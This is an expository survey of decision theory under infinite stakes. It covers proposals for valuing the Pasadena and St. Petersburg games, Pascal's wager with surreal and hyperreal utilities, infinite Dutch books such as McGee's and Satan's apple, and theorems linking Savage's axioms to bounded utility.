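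The method also helps with the worry that the problem might spread to ordinary choices. Suppose someone choosing between two restaurants thinks that, wherever they eat, they have a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting a stranger who will make them play the Pasadena game. Neither evening has an expected utility. But the game contributes the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the differences, and the person can decide by the food. This works only if the chance of meeting the stranger is exactly the same at both restaurants. If it is slightly higher at one, a small multiple of the Pasadena series remains and the method gives no answer.

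In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham describes other cases in which relative expectation fails, including one that the standard theory handles easily. A friend is about to toss a coin, and you can bet either one unit or two units on tails at even odds. If you make the small bet, the friend will use a fair coin. If you make the big bet, the friend will find out and use a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. The big bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the small one of 0, so you should make the big bet. Relative expectation does not apply because it requires a single probability for tails, and here that probability depends on your choice.

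The method also gives no answer if the Altadena and Pasadena games use different coins. Any outcome of one game can then occur with any outcome of the other, and the differences in payoff have both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss. Colyvan and Hájek have suggested pairing outcomes that have the same probability. Meacham objects that this pairing is impossible if one coin is very slightly biased, though such a small bias should hardly affect which game is better.

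### Long-run averages

Relative expectation also cannot determine whether the Pasadena game is better than nothing, because the differences in payoff are then just the game's own payoffs. Kenny Easwaran's answer starts from the average payoff over many plays. If play continues forever, then with probability 1 the average will rise above any given level at some point and fall below any given level at another. Yet after any particular large number of plays, the average is very probably close to ln 2. For any margin around ln 2, however narrow, the probability that the average of n plays lies outside it approaches zero as n increases.

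Easwaran calls ln 2 the *weak expectation* of the Pasadena game and proposes that agents value even a single play at this amount. An agent who repeatedly pays slightly more than this to play will very probably lose overall. The Altadena game has a weak expectation of 1 + ln 2, so it is worth more than Pasadena even if the games use different coins. If a game has an ordinary expected utility, its weak expectation is the same.

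Sprenger and Heesen object that this argument ignores some improbable outcomes, and that the value of the game depends on which ones. Suppose an agent considers the average of a long series of plays and ignores the worst results, whose total probability is less than one in a million. The remaining losses are bounded but the gains are not, so the expected utility is infinite. If the agent ignores the best results instead, it is minus infinity. One could insist on ignoring equally extreme gains and losses, which gives ln 2 again, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Insisting on this symmetry amounts to privileging one order of summation.

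Sprenger and Heesen would keep the weak expectation and combine it with bounded utility. Suppose that several agents have different utility functions for money, each continuous, always increasing and bounded. They prove that as the number of plays grows, all of these agents come to value the average payoff at about 69 cents. But the agents may still disagree about the price of a single play, which was the original question.

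J. McKenzie Alexander raised a different difficulty using a game whose payoff follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. The average of any number of plays has the same distribution as a single play, so it never concentrates around one value. The game therefore has no weak expectation, even though its gains and losses are symmetrical.

A later proposal by Easwaran covers this game. He leaves out every outcome whose utility is more than n units above or below zero, calculates the expected utility of the rest, and takes the limit as n increases. This limit is the *principal value*, which is 0 for the Cauchy game and ln 2 for the Pasadena game. Easwaran excludes games whose principal value depends on which outcome has a utility of zero. He does not claim that rational agents must use the method. According to Meacham, he is agnostic about it because he has no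 principled argument for cutting off gains and losses at the same distance from zero.

### Matching outcomes by rank

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined relative expectation with Easwaran's weak expectation, and allowed the value of one option compared with another to be an interval. A variant of the Pasadena game shows why this might be useful. The payoffs are the same sizes as in the original, but they are positive until the next term would take the running total of expected utility above 2, then negative until the next term would take it below 1, then positive again, and so on. The total moves back and forth between 1 and 2 forever, so it has no limit. But it is always positive, so it seems reasonable to say that the game is better than nothing.

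Meacham builds on all of these proposals. His main change is to stop pairing outcomes that occur in the same state. He ranks the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compares the two rankings point by point. Let a(x) be the utility that one finds a fraction x of the way up the ranking for option A, where each outcome takes up as much of the ranking as its probability, and define b(x) in the same way for option B. The advantage of A over B is then

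∫ (a(x) − b(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.

Each option has its own ranking with its own probabilities, so the two rankings still line up from bottom to top when Altadena and Pasadena use different coins. The difference is 1 at every point, so Altadena is better by 1. Where the differences still contain infinite gains and losses, Meacham cuts them off symmetrically, as Easwaran does, and concludes that the Pasadena game is better than nothing.

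The method always respects stochastic dominance, which leads to some odd results. Suppose a player may exchange the St. Petersburg game for a double-or-nothing version, in which they play the game, then toss another coin and get twice the prize if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The extra toss is a fair bet whatever the prize is. But the probability of winning 4 is now 1/2 × 1/2, which is the same 1/4 as before, and the probability of each larger prize is also unchanged. The only difference is that a 1/2 chance of 2 has become a 1/2 chance of 0, so stochastic dominance rules out the exchange.

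Stochastic dominance also forbids exchanging the St. Petersburg game for a double-or-nothing version, in which a further coin toss doubles the prize on tails and cancels it on heads. It forbids the same exchange with heads and tails swapped. Yet however the coins land, the average payoff of these two versions equals what the original game pays, so stochastic dominance ranks the game above two options of which it is the average. Lauwers and Vallentyne take such cases as a reason to give up stochastic dominance. Meacham keeps it and concludes that the principles it conflicts with hold only in finite cases. He argues that if an agent cares only about money, only the probability of getting each amount seems relevant to its choice.

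Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers a decision theory whose only rule is to reject any option that another available option stochastically dominates. The rule looks far too permissive, since a bet with a very favourable expected utility does not stochastically dominate doing nothing if it carries any risk of a loss.

Tarsney answers that agents are usually also uncertain about things their choice does not affect. For example, someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe has very little idea how much there is already. If this background total could easily vary by hundreds of units, a half chance of losing one unit barely changes the probability of reaching any given total, and a good enough chance of a gain can outweigh that change for every total.

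In one of Tarsney's examples, a gamble loses 1 unit with probability 1/2 and wins 2,000 with probability p. Its expected utility is positive when p is greater than 0.00025. Tarsney assumes a background total that has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 units of its central value. The gamble then stochastically dominates doing nothing only when p is above about 0.003, more than ten times the expected-utility threshold. So the theory requires agents to accept ordinary favourable bets but allows them to refuse many that depend on a tiny chance of a huge prize, including the St. Petersburg game. The drawback is that whether someone must accept a bet can depend on how uncertain they are about distant galaxies. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first, though he defends it.

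The table gives the verdicts of the four main proposals on three choices. The verdicts for Tarsney's theory are for an agent with no background uncertainty.

| Theory | Altadena or Pasadena, on different coins | Pasadena or nothing | St. Petersburg or a sure million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation | No answer | No answer | St. Petersburg |
| Weak expectation | Altadena | Pasadena | No answer |
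| Meacham | Altadena | Pasadena | St. Petersburg |
| Tarsney | Altadena | Either | Either |

Most of these theories fail to rank Baker's alternating game against getting nothing. Relative expectation, weak expectation and Meacham's theory all fail because the game has no weak expectation and no principal value, while Tarsney's theory permits either choice.

### Pascal's wager and infinite prizes

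Every prize in these games is finite, but Blaise Pascal's argument for leading a Christian life depends on a single infinite prize. It assumes that a Christian life brings infinite utility if God exists, and that every other outcome has finite utility. As long as the probability that God exists is above zero, a Christian life then has infinite expected utility, while any other life has only finite expected utility.

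Hájek objects that Pascal's argument proves too much. Suppose someone tosses a coin and becomes a Christian only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as becoming a Christian straight away. So does a plan that requires a hundred heads in a row. By regularity, anything a person does, even planning to drink beer all day, has some chance of ending in a Christian life. Every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another.

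Hájek traces this result to the number system. The usual way to add infinity to the real numbers is to add one symbol, ∞, for which ∞ + 1 = ∞ and 0.5 × ∞ = ∞, and to leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. A sure infinite prize and a small chance of it have the same expected utility because the system has only one positive infinite value.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) measures utility with John Conway's surreal numbers. These include all the real numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, which is greater than every real number, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is zero. If a Christian afterlife is worth ω, a half chance of it is worth 0.5ω, so becoming a Christian straight away is better than tossing a coin to decide whether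 to become one.

This answers the objection about coin tosses, but it does not make the wager a good argument for Christianity. Chen and Rubio consider someone who takes three gods seriously. Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. The reward is worth ω, and those who are not rewarded receive a punishment worth −ω. If there is no god, life is worth 100 either way. With credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god, following Zeus is worth (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1)ω + 10, or 0.7ω + 10, while atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus only 0.1ω + 50. The recommendation therefore depends on the evidence for each god, and Pascal had hoped to avoid relying on that evidence.

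Hájek also argues that the surreal ω is not the infinity Pascal had in mind. If salvation is the greatest possible good, salvation plus an apple is no better than salvation alone, but ω + 1 is greater than ω. Chen and Rubio doubt that this indifference to the apple is rational. In any case, the objection concerns Pascal's theology more than decision theory, which only needs a consistent way to represent an agent who values one thing infinitely more than another.

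*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and for whom the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences are orderly, though no assignment of real numbers could represent them. So a prize of infinite utility does not by itself cause trouble in a finite problem.

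### Hyperreal values

Chen and Rubio confine their theory to problems with finitely many states, so it assigns no value to the St. Petersburg or Pasadena game. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers to assign values to such gambles. Each hyperreal corresponds to an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number that Ord also calls ω, and 2, 4, 6, ... represents 2ω. He evaluates an infinite sum by treating the sequence of its running totals as a hyperreal. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has the running totals 1, 2, 3, ..., so it equals ω.

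For the St. Petersburg game, Ord takes each possible amount of utility in turn and adds up the contributions to the expected utility. The amount 1 contributes nothing because no prize has that size, 2 contributes 1, 3 contributes nothing, 4 contributes 1, and so on. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ..., and the total at position n is log₂ n, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω, so any positive real chance of a heaven worth ω is better than the game.

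The result depends on how one organises the sum. If one adds the terms toss by toss, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, ... and the same game is worth ω, as Ord acknowledges. Some comparisons also have no definite answer. When neither of two sequences stays ahead of the other permanently, the comparison depends on an *ultrafilter*, a rule for which sets of positions count. There are many ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify one of the kind Ord needs. He treats a claim as definitely true only if it is true for all of them. Baker's alternating game is worth 1 on some ultrafilters and 0 on others.

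The method even has trouble with the Petrograd game, whose prizes of 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on are each one unit more than the corresponding St. Petersburg prize. At position 8, the St. Petersburg total already includes the prize of 8, but the Petrograd total does not yet include the 9, so Petrograd is behind, with 2.75 against 3. The same happens at 16, 32 and every later power of two, by ever smaller amounts, while Petrograd is ahead at the positions in between. If the ultrafilter contains the set of powers of two, the method ranks the St. Petersburg game slightly higher, although it pays less however the coin falls. Ord recognises that his sums behave badly when all the utilities shift or double, and suggests adding up outcomes by rank from worst to best, as Meacham does, which would put Petrograd ahead again.

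### Why the St. Petersburg game has no fair value

Assigning a value to the St. Petersburg game faces a more general obstacle. Russell and Isaacs imagine an agent called Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, maximises expected value in finite gambles and respects dominance. Suppose someone offers her a sure thing, such as money, a priceless painting or true love, in exchange for a ticket to the game. Either some finite number of dollars is at least as good as the sure thing, or it is better than every finite number of dollars.

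If, for some n, n dollars are at least as good as the sure thing, then the game is better than the sure thing, because it is better than its own truncation after n tosses, which is worth n dollars. Otherwise, the sure thing is better than any prize the game could pay. Someone who gives it up for a ticket is certain to end up with something worse, so by dominance the sure thing is better than the game. These are the only two cases, so whatever Lin pays for the ticket is either too little or too much.

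A bet that pays one dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin. No coin has that value, but someone could mint one. A St. Petersburg ticket is different, because nothing anyone could create would be worth exactly as much, except something equally uncertain, such as another ticket.

Russell and Isaacs point out that introducing new kinds of numbers does not help. Suppose a theory gives the game a utility of any kind, whether real, surreal or hyperreal, and some sure outcome has exactly that utility. The argument applies to this outcome too, so the outcome must be either better or worse than the game. So no theory can represent Lin's preferences if it gives every gamble a utility on the same scale as outcomes and respects dominance on that scale. Chen and Rubio's published theory avoids this problem because it leaves out gambles with infinitely many outcomes. They hope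 to extend it to such gambles, but an extension of this form could not represent Lin's preferences.

The argument applies directly to Ord's value. A sure outcome worth log₂ ω is better than every prize in the game, but his theory makes it no better than a ticket. Someone could therefore trade it for a ticket, knowing that they would regret the trade however the coin landed. Ord accepts this as a drawback. Denying that any sure outcome can have such a small infinite value would avoid the problem, but it would conflict with his method, which gives sure outcomes values of that kind elsewhere. An endless life with one good moment at each of times 1, 4, 9 and so on is worth about the square root of ω, and he wants to use the same sums for lives, gambles and infinite populations. His best guess is that in infinite cases one should give up the principle that a gamble cannot be worth more than every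 one of its possible outcomes. This weakens his case for the hyperreals, since part of their appeal in Pascal's wager was that they satisfied dominance where ∞ did not.

### When an extension repairs the theory

An extension of the theory is good evidence that the original failure was only a modelling limitation if the extension still weights utilities by probabilities, agrees with the old theory wherever the old theory gave a clear answer, and gets its new verdicts from principles that the old theory's supporters already accepted.

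The failure to rank Altadena above Pasadena when both use the same coin meets this standard. Relative expectation subtracts one gamble's utilities from the other's in each state before adding, rather than adding first. For ordinary gambles, both methods give the same ranking when the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Relative expectation gives no answer about the friend's coin, which is a reason to prefer Meacham's version but does not show that the original idea was wrong. The problem of mixed strategies in Pascal's wager is similar, since the theory never needed to imply that a half chance of an infinite good is as good as a certainty of it.

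The value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game is harder to classify. Weak expectations, principal values and Meacham's theory all lead to this value, which is some evidence for it. But if Sprenger and Heesen are right, these methods agree because they all exclude extreme gains and losses symmetrically. Fine's proof shows that an agent can reject this symmetry without violating any of the original axioms. So the original theory was incomplete here, and the extensions add a new claim about what is rational.

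The argument uses only dominance and the values of finite gambles, so Lin's problem is not a limitation of the number system. Her preferences could still be rational, since an agent can rank gambles without giving each a value. But Russell and Isaacs argue that she also violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, an infinite version of one of the main principles behind expected utility theory. In their example, she pays for a trip to swap her St. Petersburg ticket for another one plus a small bonus. Before the swap, she learns what the other ticket has won. Whatever the amount, she then prefers to keep her own ticket, so she is certain to have wasted the fare.

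## Infinite series of choices that end in a sure loss

Lin wastes her fare because of how she values one unusual gamble, but an endless series of much simpler bets, each with a finite expected gain, can also lead to a certain loss. Some philosophers have argued from such cases that utility must be bounded, or that probabilities must obey a stricter rule of addition. These arguments extend the Dutch book argument from finitely many bets to infinitely many.

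### Finite Dutch books

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. If they buy both, they pay $1.20 for a certain $1. Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that anyone whose credences violate the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book of this kind. He did so only in passing, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, led to considerable debate about what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument works.

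The person could refuse to bet, so the argument must rest on more than the loss. Arntzenius and colleagues think the best version concerns the person's judgements. Someone who judges each ticket to be a good buy is committed to judging the pair a good buy, but can also work out that the pair loses money. Arntzenius and colleagues call the step from the single bets to the whole package the Bet Agglomeration Principle.

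An agent who values every dollar equally can safely move from accepting each bet to accepting all of them when there are finitely many, because the expected value of the sum is the sum of the expected values. If each of ten bets has a positive expected value, so do the ten together, and they must make a profit in at least one possible outcome. Finitely many such bets therefore can't guarantee a loss for an agent who obeys the axioms.

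### McGee's book

In 1999 Vann McGee described a Dutch book against agents who obey all the axioms but have unbounded utility. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent may take any of an endless list of bets. Each bet is void in all but two cases.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
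| 2 | $4 on toss 1 | $9 on toss 2 | −2 + 2.25 = 0.25 |
| 3 | $10 on toss 2 | $21 on toss 3 | −2.5 + 2.625 = 0.125 |
| 4 | $22 on toss 3 | $45 on toss 4 | −2.75 + 2.8125 = 0.0625 |

Each loss is twice the previous one plus $2, and each win is twice the previous one plus $3. The expected values are all positive and add up to $2, so an agent who values every dollar equally seems to have good reason to take every bet. But an agent who takes them all loses exactly $1 however the coin lands. If tails first comes on toss 1, the agent wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it first comes on toss 2, the agent wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. Whenever tails first comes, the agent wins one bet and loses $1 more than that on the next. If tails never comes, the agent loses $1 on bet 1.

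This does not happen with any finite number of bets. The first N bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2^N dollars. For example, the first ten together lose $1 if the first tails comes within nine tosses, win $3,069 if it comes on the tenth, and pay nothing if it comes later. The win has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, but it adds almost $3 to the expected value, while the very probable loss of $1 subtracts less than $1.

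An eleventh bet would turn that win into a loss of $1 and add a new win about twice as large and half as likely. A finite series always has a last win that no later bet cancels, but in the endless series each win is cancelled by a later bet, so the $3 disappears and an expected value close to 2 becomes −1. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version with different stakes in which every bet is worth exactly £1. The first N bets are worth £N, but all of them together still lose £1.

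### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues use a puzzle that involves no chance to explain what goes wrong. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much of the apple as possible.

Satan points out that Eve is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many others, she can add piece 1 without having to leave. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she is better off with the extra piece. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

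In the simultaneous version, Eve decides all at once which pieces to take. Satan's argument would be sound if she had finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a wardrobe, and the green trousers look better than any others whatever else the person wears. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best. Any best outfit must include the green trousers, since changing to them would improve an outfit with any other pair. The person should therefore wear the green trousers.

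With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. Adding one more piece to any finite set is better for Eve, but taking every piece is worse than taking none. The first of two theses in Arntzenius and colleagues is that, in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to choose every option that dominates its alternative.

It follows that Eve should not take all the pieces, but this does not determine how many she should take. One suggestion is that she take a very large number, which will give her nearly all of the apple because the apple is finite. This advice would not help someone whom God allowed to choose any finite lifespan, if each extra year were as valuable as the last. We could say only that two years are a better choice than one, three better than two, and so on.

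The same thesis applies to McGee's bets when the agent chooses them all at once. Taking them all is worse than taking none, which is worse than taking the first ten. Some sets cannot be ranked this way. The odd-numbered bets, for example, have no expected value, because the series 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.625 − 2.875 + ... does not converge. But expected utility theory does not require an agent who compares whole sets to choose the one that is certain to lose.

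### Choosing one piece at a time

In the sequential version, Eve decides about piece 1, then piece 2, and so on, ever faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself to a plan, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. She then has much the same options as in the simultaneous version.

If she cannot bind herself, her best choice depends on how she expects it to affect her later choices. If taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. This influence has to be extremely reliable. If she refuses piece 1 but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

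If Eve's present choice has no influence on later ones, each piece of the apple is worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take them all, even though she loses the Garden as a result. Planning to stop after a million pieces does not help, because when she gets there, one more will still be an improvement. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so should recommend taking piece 37. They also argue that agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan may be ruined without being irrational.

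The adviser's reasoning assumes causal decision theory, on which only the effects of a choice matter. On evidential decision theory, what a choice is evidence for also matters. If the advisers are similar, one adviser's refusal of a piece is evidence that the others will refuse theirs, which is a reason to refuse.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that the second thesis has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected. An ordinary money pump shows how much this thesis might excuse. Someone who has C, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. They end up with what they started with, minus three payments. They could have avoided this by binding themselves not to swap. If being unable to bind oneself excuses any loss that binding would have prevented, the money pump is no evidence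 against cyclic preferences either.

### What follows for bounded utility

McGee's book works only on an agent with unbounded utility, since the stakes have to grow without limit. One could conclude that rational agents have bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that unbounded utility can look coherent. Suppose Methuselah would prefer any chance of living longer, however small, to a sure dollar, as long as it was a chance of enough extra years. If the chance is p, those years must be worth more than 1/p times as much as the dollar. Since p can be as small as we like, his utility has no upper limit.

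They also show that something similar can happen when every agent has bounded utility. Suppose the bookmaker splits each of McGee's bets from the second onwards into small ones and offers each to a different person, who risks losing $1 for a gain of more than $2 that is half as likely as the loss. Each bet is good for the person who takes it, but the bookmaker still cannot lose. Infinitely many people can even all gain money without gambling. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a line, and each friend n hands $n to friend n − 1, everyone ends up $1 richer.

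These examples spread the bets over infinitely many people, so they do not show that one person with bounded utility is in danger, but Satan's apple does. The apple is finite, so Eve's utility can have an upper limit, yet she can still reach a terrible outcome through a series of choices that are each an improvement. A bound on utility would protect her from McGee's book, but it would still be unsafe for her to judge an endless series one choice at a time. This weakens McGee's book as an argument for the bound.

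### A fair lottery over the integers

Philosophers have used infinite Dutch books in a similar way to defend *countable additivity*. Suppose there are infinitely many events, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no two of which can happen together. Under countable additivity, the probability that one of them occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity is the same rule for finitely many events.

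Countable additivity rules out a fair lottery over the integers. Suppose God picks one of infinitely many planets, each equally likely. If each planet has a positive probability, enough of them together have a probability above 1. If each has probability zero, the probabilities add up to zero, although God is certain to pick one.

In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, the archangel Gabriel believes that the lottery is fair and gives each planet an infinitesimal probability. Satan offers him a bet on each planet. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n, and otherwise receives $1/2^n. Together, the first N bets are worth almost exactly $(1 − 1/2^N) to him. But if he takes them all, he will pay $2 on one bet and receive less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1, on the others, so he is certain to lose more than $1.

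An agent who obeys countable additivity would turn down at least one of these bets. Bet n is favourable only if planet n has a probability below 1/(2^(n+1) + 1). These limits (1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on) add up to about 0.43, so the probabilities, which must add up to 1, cannot all be below them.

Arntzenius and colleagues think that Gabriel's loss is not a sign of irrationality, because the Bet Agglomeration Principle fails for infinite packages. McGee's book supports their view, since its victim loses despite obeying countable additivity. Lopez-Wild replies that the two books differ importantly, because the running total in Gabriel's stays between −$2 and $1 after any number of bets, while in McGee's it can be arbitrarily large. The statistician David Freedman showed that there is a Dutch book with bounded running totals against anyone who violates countable additivity. An agent who obeys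 it is safe from such books, because the expected value of the whole series is the limit of the expected running totals.

Lopez-Wild concludes that agents can avoid such losses and are irrational if they don't. The paper's final argument replaces Freedman's condition with the requirement that the expected running totals approach the expected value of the whole book. But Gabriel's book fails this test by his own credences, because the expected totals approach $1 while the whole book loses more than $1. The argument must therefore rely on the bound on running totals. Lopez-Wild defends a bound by pointing out that real gamblers have limited funds, but they also cannot make infinitely many bets.

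*Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* slightly generalises the Dutch book framework to allow giving up countable additivity for this lottery while keeping it in most applications of probability.

A stronger reason to doubt Gabriel's credences does not depend on infinitely many bets. He thinks God is as likely to pick an odd-numbered planet as an even-numbered one. We can divide the planets into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Whichever group Gabriel learns the planet is in, his credence in an odd number will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and he knows this in advance. By choosing other groups, he can make his credence end up at any fraction between 0 and 1. Arntzenius and colleagues admit that this counts against their view.

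### Discontinuity at infinity

In all these cases, a sequence of ever better options leads to a bad one. Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek call this *discontinuity at infinity*, meaning that the limiting option is worth much less than the limit of the values of the options leading to it. In another example, from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers a man in purgatory two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell, and makes the same offer again each time the man is about to leave hell. If he accepts ten offers and then stops, he has earned twenty days in heaven, but if he accepts them all, he spends eternity in hell.

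Let A be the option of taking all the pieces of the apple, and let A_n be the option of taking only the first n. The options A_n converge on A as n grows, because Eve takes any given piece under A and under every A_n from some point on. But A is worse than A_1, A_1 is worse than A_2, and so on. A series of improvements therefore leads Eve back to where she began, much like someone with cyclic preferences.

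Her preferences are transitive, but she is still vulnerable to a kind of money pump. Suppose she starts with A and pays a tiny fee to exchange it for A_1, a smaller fee to exchange that for A_2, and so on, with each fee worth less to her than the extra apple. After infinitely many exchanges, she has A again and has paid all the fees. This could not happen if the value of her options were continuous, because the values of A_1, A_2 and so on would have to approach the value of A, which is impossible if they start above it and keep rising.

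Bartha, Barker and Hájek also consider whether Eve could save herself by predicting her own choices. Suppose she will stop for good once she refuses a piece. She gives probability 0.01 to taking every piece, and 0.99/2^n to taking exactly n pieces. By the time she has taken eleven pieces, the probability that she will take them all has risen above 0.9, which gives her a strong reason to stop. But if she can foresee that she will stop, she should have given zero probability to taking them all, and then the reason to stop disappears.

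They model this as a process in which Eve keeps revising her predictions according to which choices those predictions make best. The process stops only when she is certain, for every piece, whether she would take it if she reached it. At some of these stopping points she stays in the Garden, but only because the rule for revising probabilities never changes a 0 or a 1. They conclude that if neither binding nor deliberation solves the problem, money pump arguments are invalid, since Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

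### Do pragmatic arguments show too much?

A pragmatic argument criticises a principle of choice by showing that people who follow it will lose out. Martin Peterson asks whether such arguments show too much, since they seem to count against expected utility theory as well as its rivals. His case, Jacob's Ladder, is an endless series of bets. In a simple case of this kind, Jacob starts with $1 and tosses a fair coin as often as he likes. Heads triples his money and tails takes it all. Each bet multiplies his expected wealth by 1.5, but if he never stops, he loses everything with probability 1. Peterson would rather rethink how much pragmatic arguments can show than give up decision theory.

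Bales defends causal decision theory in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*. He thinks a loss counts against a theory only if the agent could have foreseen and avoided it, and gained nothing to compensate for it. If Jacob is certain he will take every later bet, then under causal decision theory he should stop now, because going on means losing his dollar. If he is not certain, he does not foresee the loss, so it does not count against the theory.

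This reply does not work for Eve when her choices have no influence on each other, because refusing one piece does not stop her from taking the rest. Bales has another reply for this case, which is that every sequence of choices open to Eve is worse than some other. If it is irrational to end up with less than one could foreseeably have had, then every sequence is irrational, and causal decision theory is not at fault for leading her to an irrational one. This seems too lenient, because the shortfalls differ greatly. Eve misses very little if she stops after a million pieces, but she loses the Garden if she takes them all.

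### Single choices and whole plans

One could avoid these losses by judging whole plans. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* observes that a person who is good at logic and mathematics can be exploited only if they decide separately about things they could have decided together. Deciding together is fairly easy for choices made at the same time, but often hard for choices spread over years. On this view, pragmatic arguments support advice about what preferences to have if one wants to be able to make decisions separately. Satan's apple shows that no such advice is enough when the decisions never end, since Eve's preferences are coherent and she still comes to harm.

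Arntzenius and colleagues judge whole plans when an agent makes all its choices at once, but not when it makes them in sequence. They argue that people face one decision at a time, so a rule about the whole sequence could not motivate anyone. But *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) shows that an agent facing an infinite series of choices may be unable to follow a rule about single choices every time. Suppose that an agent can press a button at one second past noon, half a second past, a third of a second past, and so on, with no first opportunity. At each opportunity, it wins by pressing if it has never pressed before, and by not pressing if it has. It cannot win every time. If it ever wins by pressing, it had never pressed before, so it lost at every earlier opportunity. If it never presses, it loses every time.

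Whether an infinite book is a good objection depends on whether some available plan is unbeaten, meaning that no other available plan is better. With finitely many plans and transitive preferences, there is always an unbeaten plan, so someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C lacks one only because of their preferences. Eve lacks one although her preferences are transitive. So does an agent facing any book in which each bet is an improvement whatever else the agent accepts. Any plan that leaves out a bet is worse than the same plan with that bet added, and the only plan that includes every bet is sure to lose. Such a book is a good objection to judging bets one at a time, but not to unbounded utility or the fair lottery.

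A book can be a stronger objection if its bets are merely acceptable. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he may say "0" every time and win nothing. But no plan is better than always saying "1". They think Fred is irrational if he was able to form the intention to follow this plan and didn't, but not if he was unable to.

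Gabriel can lose in the same way if he gives each planet a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that for each planet, Satan asks him for a free ticket that pays $1 if God picks that planet. Each gift has an expected cost of zero, so Gabriel may give Satan every ticket, which is certain to lose him $1, although no plan is better than giving none. This is a better objection to his credences than Satan's original bets, but he can answer it by going back to infinitesimal probabilities. Each gift then has an infinitesimal expected cost, so he should refuse them all.

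## Theorems against unbounded utility

A theorem is harder to dismiss as too strange to learn from than a case like Satan's apple or Gabriel's lottery. It proves that several principles cannot all be true, even though each looks reasonable. In a number of theorems about rational choice, one of these principles is that utility is unbounded. Anyone who accepts that principle has to reject another, but the proof does not determine which, or whether it would be better to reject unbounded utility instead. That depends on the reasons for each principle, and especially on whether it is a demand of rationality or an assumption that makes the mathematics easier.

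### Bounded utility in Savage's theory

Savage's theory starts from an agent's preferences among *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it does not. Savage stated seven axioms, P1 to P7, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) reports that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered only later that the axioms also require utility to be bounded.

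The limit follows from a few features of the theory. Savage's agent has preferences among all acts, and every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act. P6 makes the states so finely divisible that some events have probability 1/2, others 1/4, and so on. If utility has no upper limit, one of the acts is therefore a St. Petersburg game. Under P7, an act that is at least as good as every possible outcome of another act is at least as good as that other act.

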